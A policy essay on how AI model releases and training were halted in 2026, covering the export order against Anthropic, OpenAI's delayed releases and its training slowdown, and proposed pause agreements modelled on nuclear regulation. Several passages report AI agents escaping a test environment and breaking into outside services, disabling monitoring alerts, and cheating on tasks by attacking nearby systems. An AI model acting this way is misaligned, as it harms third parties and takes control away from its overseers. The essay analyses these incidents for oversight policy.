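In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, no American official had an obvious way to order an AI model off the market. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold a new model from the public, and OpenAI agreed. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its own training.

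### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 organisations responsible for critical software, could use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

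A limited release is only a partial halt, because the developer can keep training the model and supplying it to a few customers. Anthropic chose this one itself, in consultation with US security agencies.

The government soon wanted more say over who got access to Mythos. When Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations, the White House objected on grounds of security and scarce computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that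 officials suspected of having ties to China.

Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, but *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company acted without any such threat. By early June, then, Anthropic still chose its customers, but officials expected to approve them.

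On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners.

### The directive of 12 June

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

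Officials phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In a series of calls, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow and did not expose Fable's most dangerous abilities. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The two sides give different accounts of the afternoon. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials told Politico that they had urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on a fix. One called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat.

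In both accounts, officials demanded or urged a withdrawal before Lutnick's letter arrived. If Anthropic had complied by mid-afternoon, this would have been a negotiated halt, though about as voluntary as a reactor shutdown that the owner agrees to an hour before the NRC signs an order.

Anthropic may have thought an order was unlikely. It had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said nobody had objected. An export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) also said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. But if the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, Anthropic had some warning.

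### A ban on foreigners that stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

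The export rule allowed American customers to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. American companies therefore lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their own software.

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that he had given no specific details. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

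Anthropic objected to the process as well as the decision. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer could prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

The government objected mostly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and "moved to fix or pause access". Officials were also baffled that Amodei would not take down a model with a known security problem, because they had heard him compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb.

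The published evidence favors Anthropic on the technical argument. Amazon's report described software flaws that Fable had identified, and Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

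The officials have a stronger case on timing. They could hardly have verified Anthropic's claims in one afternoon, and withdrawing Fable for a few days while they checked would probably have hurt the company less than what followed.

### An order on doubtful legal ground

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department can send one without consulting other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, confirmed to a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office.

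It is unclear whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. In 2016 the department explained that a technology was not released just because someone could gain access to it. The department could reply that a foreign developer can train its own model on Fable's answers and so extract some of the technology without seeing the weights.

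The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and four members of Congress from both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic still complied at once. Even an order of uncertain legality can stop a company in an evening if disobeying it risks criminal penalties and a court ruling might take months.

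### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no technical standard for lifting the restrictions, so the two sides had to negotiate one. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think are impossible.

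Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the talks went better once Amodei took a less active part and a co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

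Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after almost nineteen days. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but would also refuse harmless coding requests more often. It also said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that describes their view fairly, it is hard to see why the old safeguards had justified an emergency order.

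Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing;
- to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes;
- to provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
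- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

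This halt was ordered. Anthropic had not agreed beforehand to stop, and did so because a binding directive left it no lawful way to continue serving foreign users. It resumed on negotiated terms that it had helped to write. Since 30 June its position has been rather like that of a reactor owner under a confirmatory action letter, because it has made recorded promises and could still face an order.

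However, the promises are much vaguer than those in the NRC's letters. A reactor owner that has agreed to replace a pump knows whether it has done so, but Anthropic can't be sure what would count as failing to cooperate on protocols. That gives Lutnick a lot of freedom to decide that Anthropic has broken its promise.

### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, twelve days after the directive, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that, at the government's request, the company's next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners. The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The offices wanted OpenAI to supply the model only to government-approved partners while the administration built a system for testing new models. A source said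 the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

The limited preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave the government the names of proposed customers and the government responded. Neither side announced an end date, though Altman hoped for a full release a couple of weeks later. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after thirteen days.

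A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release their models. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing.

OpenAI also presented the preview as something it had agreed to. But it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

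No rule required OpenAI to wait, as the White House said, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By the stricter test, the preview was agreed rather than voluntary.

It was also a better deal for OpenAI than Anthropic got, because OpenAI lost thirteen days of general sales but never had to withdraw a product that customers relied on. It was less favorable to customers left off the list. Roytburg and Nolan cite critics who say there were no published criteria and no appeal. One critic, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's wider approach "a backdoor licensing regime".

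### OpenAI slows its own training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, and gave an update on 1 September. The response had several parts, though news reports often treated it as one pause.

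| What stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Case by case, with some code execution back "fairly quickly" |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident, on a date OpenAI did not give | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On a date OpenAI did not give | 28 August |
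| Work on the Astra model that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | As each piece of work met the rules |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It held back the largest run for longer while it trained smaller models and studied their behaviour. On 1 September it was still delaying some smaller experimental runs.

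The Astra restrictions had a separate cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The official did not mention the training pause.

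#### Who decided, and who checked

OpenAI itself decided when to halt and when to resume. Its finding of 7 August was based on expert assessments and its own evaluations. It then wrote the new security rules, decided that the large run met them, and concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra went on sale two days later.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and chose which to publish.

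On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's abilities, and by September external testers had been trying to defeat its safeguards. But OpenAI did not say that anyone outside the company had confirmed that training had stopped, or had to agree before it resumed. On 18 August it was still only planning to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

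The new rules contain a clear trigger for smaller pauses. If automated monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the activity if they can't. This is much more precise than anything in the company's published framework about when to stop a whole training programme, though OpenAI's own staff still make the decision.

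#### Was the slowdown voluntary?

The training pause can reasonably be called voluntary in the strict sense, because OpenAI could lawfully have continued and no official had publicly suggested an order against training. It was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Whether the delay to Astra's release was voluntary is less clear, because after June OpenAI had good reason to expect government interest in a model with stronger hacking abilities than GPT-5.6.

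OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, so a second incident would have been very damaging. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

OpenAI also paused without Anthropic, its main rival. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, although its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that developers and countries needed tools to coordinate this sort of pacing, but the company evidently did not consider coordination essential for a pause of a few weeks.

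### The four cases compared

| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI's slowdown, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of halt | Chosen | Ordered, with a negotiated exit | Requested | Chosen |
| Notice | Announced with the model | 90 minutes, according to Anthropic | Altman told staff two days before the preview | Two-week pause disclosed on 18 August |
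| Time to stop | Not yet on public sale | Under five hours from the letter | Not yet on public sale | Immediate for some research |
| Scope | Public release | Foreigners in law, everyone in practice | Public release | Some research and training, and Astra's release |
| Published reasons | Hacking ability | Few from the government, more from leaked letters | Security concerns | The July incident and Astra's abilities |
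| Outside checks | Consultation with US agencies | CAISI tested the safeguards | CAISI tested the model | External testing of safeguards, but no outside approval to resume training |
| Exit condition | Safeguards that Anthropic thought adequate for a public version | Safeguards and promises that satisfied Commerce | No published standard | OpenAI's own security and safety rules |
| Length | Two months, until Fable 5 | Nearly 19 days for Fable | 13 days | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |

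The order worked quickly on a product already in public use, but it was the bluntest of the four measures and the least well explained. The public learned most of what Lutnick had written from journalists who had seen his letters. OpenAI gave a much fuller explanation, though by 18 August it had not published its promised technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

Only OpenAI's own decision stopped any training. The Commerce Department restricted who could use two finished models, and the White House asked for a slower release of a third. Neither measure prevented developers from building more powerful models in the meantime. The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI's testing operation, so limits on sales would not have prevented it.

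The OpenAI pause was also the hardest to check. Anyone with an account could see on the night of 12 June that Fable had stopped working. But OpenAI's existing products kept working when it held back its largest training run, so customers had only the company's word that the run had stopped.

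## Whether the model carries over to AI

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 was hard to check, and no American regulator had clear authority to order it. The NRC can send inspectors to a reactor and order a shutdown, so its agreements rarely have either problem. Agreed AI pauses would have to work in harder conditions. The argument for them has five premises:

1. A developer that agrees to pause stops sooner than one that waits for an order.
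2. The government has a usable order in reserve.
3. Outsiders can tell whether training has stopped.
4. Stopping does not hand the field to rivals.
5. The developer and the government can both say what would justify resuming.

If all five are true, governments should try to negotiate a pause before ordering one. The second and third matter most. If agreement were slow, a government with a good order ready could issue it. But if nobody can detect or punish a breach, a developer that wants to resume has little reason to wait.

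### How soon a developer stops

The Hugging Face break-in supports the first premise. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the July incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state therefore didn't ask a court for an order until almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

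The obvious counterexample is the directive of 12 June, which took Anthropic's Fable off the market in an evening after talks that afternoon had failed. But the Commerce Department already had a statute it could use against a finished product with foreign users, and it had no comparable statute for stopping a training run.

A developer can also stop before anything has gone wrong, when an official would have little evidence to justify an order. In November, Anthropic disclosed a six-week delay of this kind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that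 no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

The drawback is that a developer acting alone also chooses how long to stop. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve later models. Amodei, its chief executive, said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shorter of those periods. Agreement does seem to stop work sooner, but partly because the developer gives up less.

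### Are export controls enough of a threat?

Export controls are the closest thing the federal government has to an order it could impose if an AI company refused to halt voluntarily. They have worked twice, first when Lutnick used them against Anthropic and again when OpenAI, after seeing this, agreed to delay GPT-5.6.

Both cases concerned who could use a finished model. An export rule restricts what a company may transfer to foreigners, so a developer could obey it and still train a more dangerous model with American staff. The June directive did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, and a similar rule might slow a laboratory that employed many foreigners, but the slowdown would depend on the staff's citizenship rather than on how dangerous the training run was.

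The Commerce Department could use the threat indirectly, by telling a developer to pause a run or lose the foreign customers for its existing products. This might well work, because those customers bring in a lot of money. But it would be harder to defend in court than the June directive, whose legality was already doubtful. The developer also wouldn't know from the threat what it had to fix, because the penalty would be unrelated to the hazard. The NRC, by contrast, threatens a reactor owner with an order imposing the same shutdown it has asked the owner to accept.

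Export controls are therefore a fairly good reserve power over releases but a poor one over training. The European Commission's new powers are similarly limited because they apply to models on the European market.

Congress could fill the gap. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, but Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. The disagreement matters for agreed pauses because a federal law that lets Washington block releases might remove some of California's existing powers without giving anyone the power to stop training.

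### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's suit could lead to a court order covering training. He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

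Xinhua reports that the suit seeks an injunction requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a clean river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public. An order against training models without adequate safeguards would work as a conditional halt, because OpenAI would have to stop any training run that lacked them.

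A consent decree is therefore a possible outcome. California lawyers usually call it a stipulated judgment, but it works in much the same way.

OpenAI has some reason to settle. According to the complaint, it admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A trial would make details of the others public. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company would engage "constructively" with Bonta's office, though he complained that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides have also made a deal before. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that included security commitments and an internal committee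 to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting.

That earlier agreement did not prevent the break-in. The new case is also much less certain to succeed than an FDA injunction case, which a drug maker's lawyers know the government nearly always wins. Bonta must persuade a judge that developing AI carelessly can be a public nuisance. OpenAI may prefer to test that argument in court, especially if it expects other states to copy any settlement.

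The fines are unlikely to change OpenAI's mind. The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger total, but the demands for an injunction and for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations are probably the more serious threats.

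Courts can also act before trial. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in a case about ChatGPT that began on 1 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. The case concerns alleged unfair and deceptive trade practices in a consumer product, not the training of new models, but a state worried about a particular training run could use the same procedure.

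### Checking that training has stopped

A reactor that has shut down stops sending power to the grid. A data centre may look exactly the same from outside after a training run stops, because the developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train something else. A sharp fall in the building's electricity use would be good evidence of a halt, but an observer would learn almost nothing if use didn't fall sharply.

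So the check has to happen inside the company. An assessor would need to see which jobs the chips were running, where the developer kept the paused model's weights, and whether anyone had copied them to rented chips elsewhere. The assessor would also need to know what counts as the same run, because a developer could stop a run and continue it from the last saved version under a new project name.

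In autumn 2026, both leading American AI developers gave access to outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which set the scope of each organisation's work. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

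These arrangements could make a halt verifiable if they covered training records. A statement that a run was still stopped on a given date would reveal few trade secrets, so a developer would have little excuse to redact it. Delay would be a bigger problem than redaction. If a pause lasted two weeks and the assessors' report came out a month later, the public would learn of a breach only after the pause was due to end.

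In its first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company's progress had sped up considerably. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because the details could help other developers go faster. That was a sensible reason, but readers still had to trust METR's judgement on the central question. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, and it may be enough for a simple finding such as "the run is stopped".

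Bank examiners work for a government that can act on their findings, whereas METR's staff can only report theirs and depend on the developer for continued access. A law could reduce that dependence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

AI agents may be able to interfere with the monitoring used to verify a halt, a problem that reactor inspectors don't face. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Assessors who relied on logs that those agents could alter might certify a halt that had not happened. They would need a separate copy of the records that no AI agent at the company could reach.

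In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow progress across the industry (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The third premise is probably achievable now for one willing developer with assessors already on site, but it is not achievable for a developer that is unwilling or in another country.

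### Pausing together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the usual objection to the fourth premise. Developers might all be better off if everyone slowed down, but one that did so alone would be at a disadvantage.

Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week pause, and all of it in a 90-day pause, if its rivals kept working. If every American developer waits the same 90 days, their order doesn't change, and only developers outside the rule catch up.

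The objection holds for long pauses but is exaggerated for short ones, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused alone. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed either, as Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei disclosed the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any pause is ruinous.

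A joint pause could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If three developers promised each other not to train larger models until spring, they would be agreeing to hold back better products, which is close to what the law is meant to prevent. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that competition law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic suggested in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors.

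A safety motive may not be a defence in a federal competition case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The state legislators who led the drafting of three AI laws nevertheless urged developers in a September letter to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). A letter from state legislators can't protect the developers from a federal case.

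Congress could exempt safety pauses from antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Or the government could make a separate agreement with each developer and set the same dates for all of them. Separate agreements would be closer to how the NRC works, since each confirmatory action letter records one licensee's promises. They would probably be safer legally than a pact between rivals, though a court might still ask whether the rivals had arranged them among themselves.

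Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, if one developer's model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, the others would also pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts were not asked to give up a lead worth billions of dollars, so the survey is better evidence of what they thought developers should do than of what a company would do.

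Foreign developers are the hardest part of the premise. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he believes "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline would help each government warn the other about an accident, but it couldn't show either of them that the other's developers had stopped training. For now, an agreed American pause has to be short enough for the country to accept losing some of its lead.

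### Knowing when to resume

Edison and the NRC disagreed about San Onofre, but they could measure how worn the tubes were. There is no equally good measure of whether an AI model is safe to keep training. The Commerce Department had no published standard when it restricted Fable in June, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume in August.

Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and rigour of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". Verification may get harder. Boone reports that OpenAI published research this autumn finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer that promised to stay paused until it proved its model was aligned might never be able to resume, so it would probably refuse to sign.

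OpenAI's leaders have made the condition even more demanding. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, proof of alignment would not be enough to justify resuming.

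The best reply is to write a narrower condition that addresses the cause of the pause. If agents escaped from a test environment, the developer can resume once outside experts have tried to break out of the rebuilt environment for an agreed time and failed. Anthropic's two reasons for delaying its next model differ in how easily outsiders could test them. An outside team could check whether the weights were secure by trying to steal them. Whether the alignment work had improved enough is a much vaguer question, and Anthropic will answer it itself.

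With a fixed waiting period, such as 14 days, everyone can tell when it ends, but a developer can satisfy it by doing nothing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a set delay. She is right about the aim, but combining a fixed minimum with a narrow test would be more practical than using either alone, since the minimum would give assessors time to do the test properly.

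The fifth premise therefore holds when a specific, testable failure caused the halt, but it mostly fails when the worry is that the next model will be too capable.

### The 2026 proposals and their opponents

"Pacing the Frontier" is the most modest of the current proposals. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request addresses the third premise directly and leaves the second for later.

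Amodei had gone further by September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which models improve so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he turned this into an outline for legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside each company, the 60- to 90-day wait, and government authority to block training or releases. Of the proposals here, his plan comes closest to giving AI the kind of order that makes a confirmatory action letter work.

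Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a pause commitment of a sort, though only a change of mind at Anthropic would trigger it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has made two objections. In one, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Companies can slow down without permission. OpenAI had paused some training the month before, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. The main difficulty is that a company can't slow its rivals, and competition law may forbid it to arrange a slowdown with them.

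His second objection was that the November plan amounted to regulatory capture. He wrote that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen note the usual answer that small models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download and modify them.

Sacks has a point about audits and risk assessments, which cost roughly the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A law could exempt small developers, and the details of that exemption would show whether he was right. His charge of regulatory capture is much weaker against the waiting period, which wouldn't affect a startup that isn't training frontier models. It would mainly delay companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are the ones asking for it, though they might still gain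 if it also held back their closest challenger.

Sacks prefers self-regulation. Basu reports that when six companies signed the White House accord in September, Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on AI safety.

Some critics inside the companies think pacing is not enough and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would only postpone the problem. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe the companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

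The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the widest membership, but its signatories commit to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts would help if they made clear to other developers when to consider pausing, but the call does not oblige developers to do so.

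### A one-page agreement to pause

Suppose a developer's agents break out of a test environment during a large training run. The developer calls CAISI at the Commerce Department and agrees to stop. CAISI then writes down the terms, as NRC staff would. The table lists clauses the document might contain, each borrowed from a confirmatory action letter (CAL), a confirmatory order or a consent decree.

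| Clause | Terms | Borrowed from | Support in present American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer stops the run today. It trains nothing further from the same weights, under any name, and does not use them in research | CAL that suspends work | **None to compel the stop.** California can fine a breach if the promise is in the developer's SB 53 framework |
| Notice of changes | The developer writes to CAISI ten working days before changing or dropping a commitment | CAL reporting duties | **None.** SB 53 allows disclosure up to 30 days after a change |
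| Outside check | Two assessors see live records of what the chips are running, and may talk to CAISI without the developer | Morton Grove's decree | A private contract only |
| Exit condition | Training resumes when CAISI confirms in writing that outside experts attacked the rebuilt environment for 200 hours and did not get out. Silence is not permission | Med-Pharmex's decree | **None** |
| Penalty | $12 million for each day of forbidden training | Liquidated damages in a decree | **Doubtful without a court judgment** |
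| Publication | The agreement appears today, and the assessors' findings appear each Friday without delay | Confirmatory order | No duty to publish, but laws against deception cover false statements |

The penalty must be large enough that the expected loss from breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. Suppose the pause has 20 days left and each day of training is worth $10 million to the developer, so restarting would gain it $200 million. If the assessors had a 90% chance of noticing, the penalty would have to be about $222 million, or just over $11 million for each remaining day. Under SB 53, California could fine the developer at most $1 million per violation.

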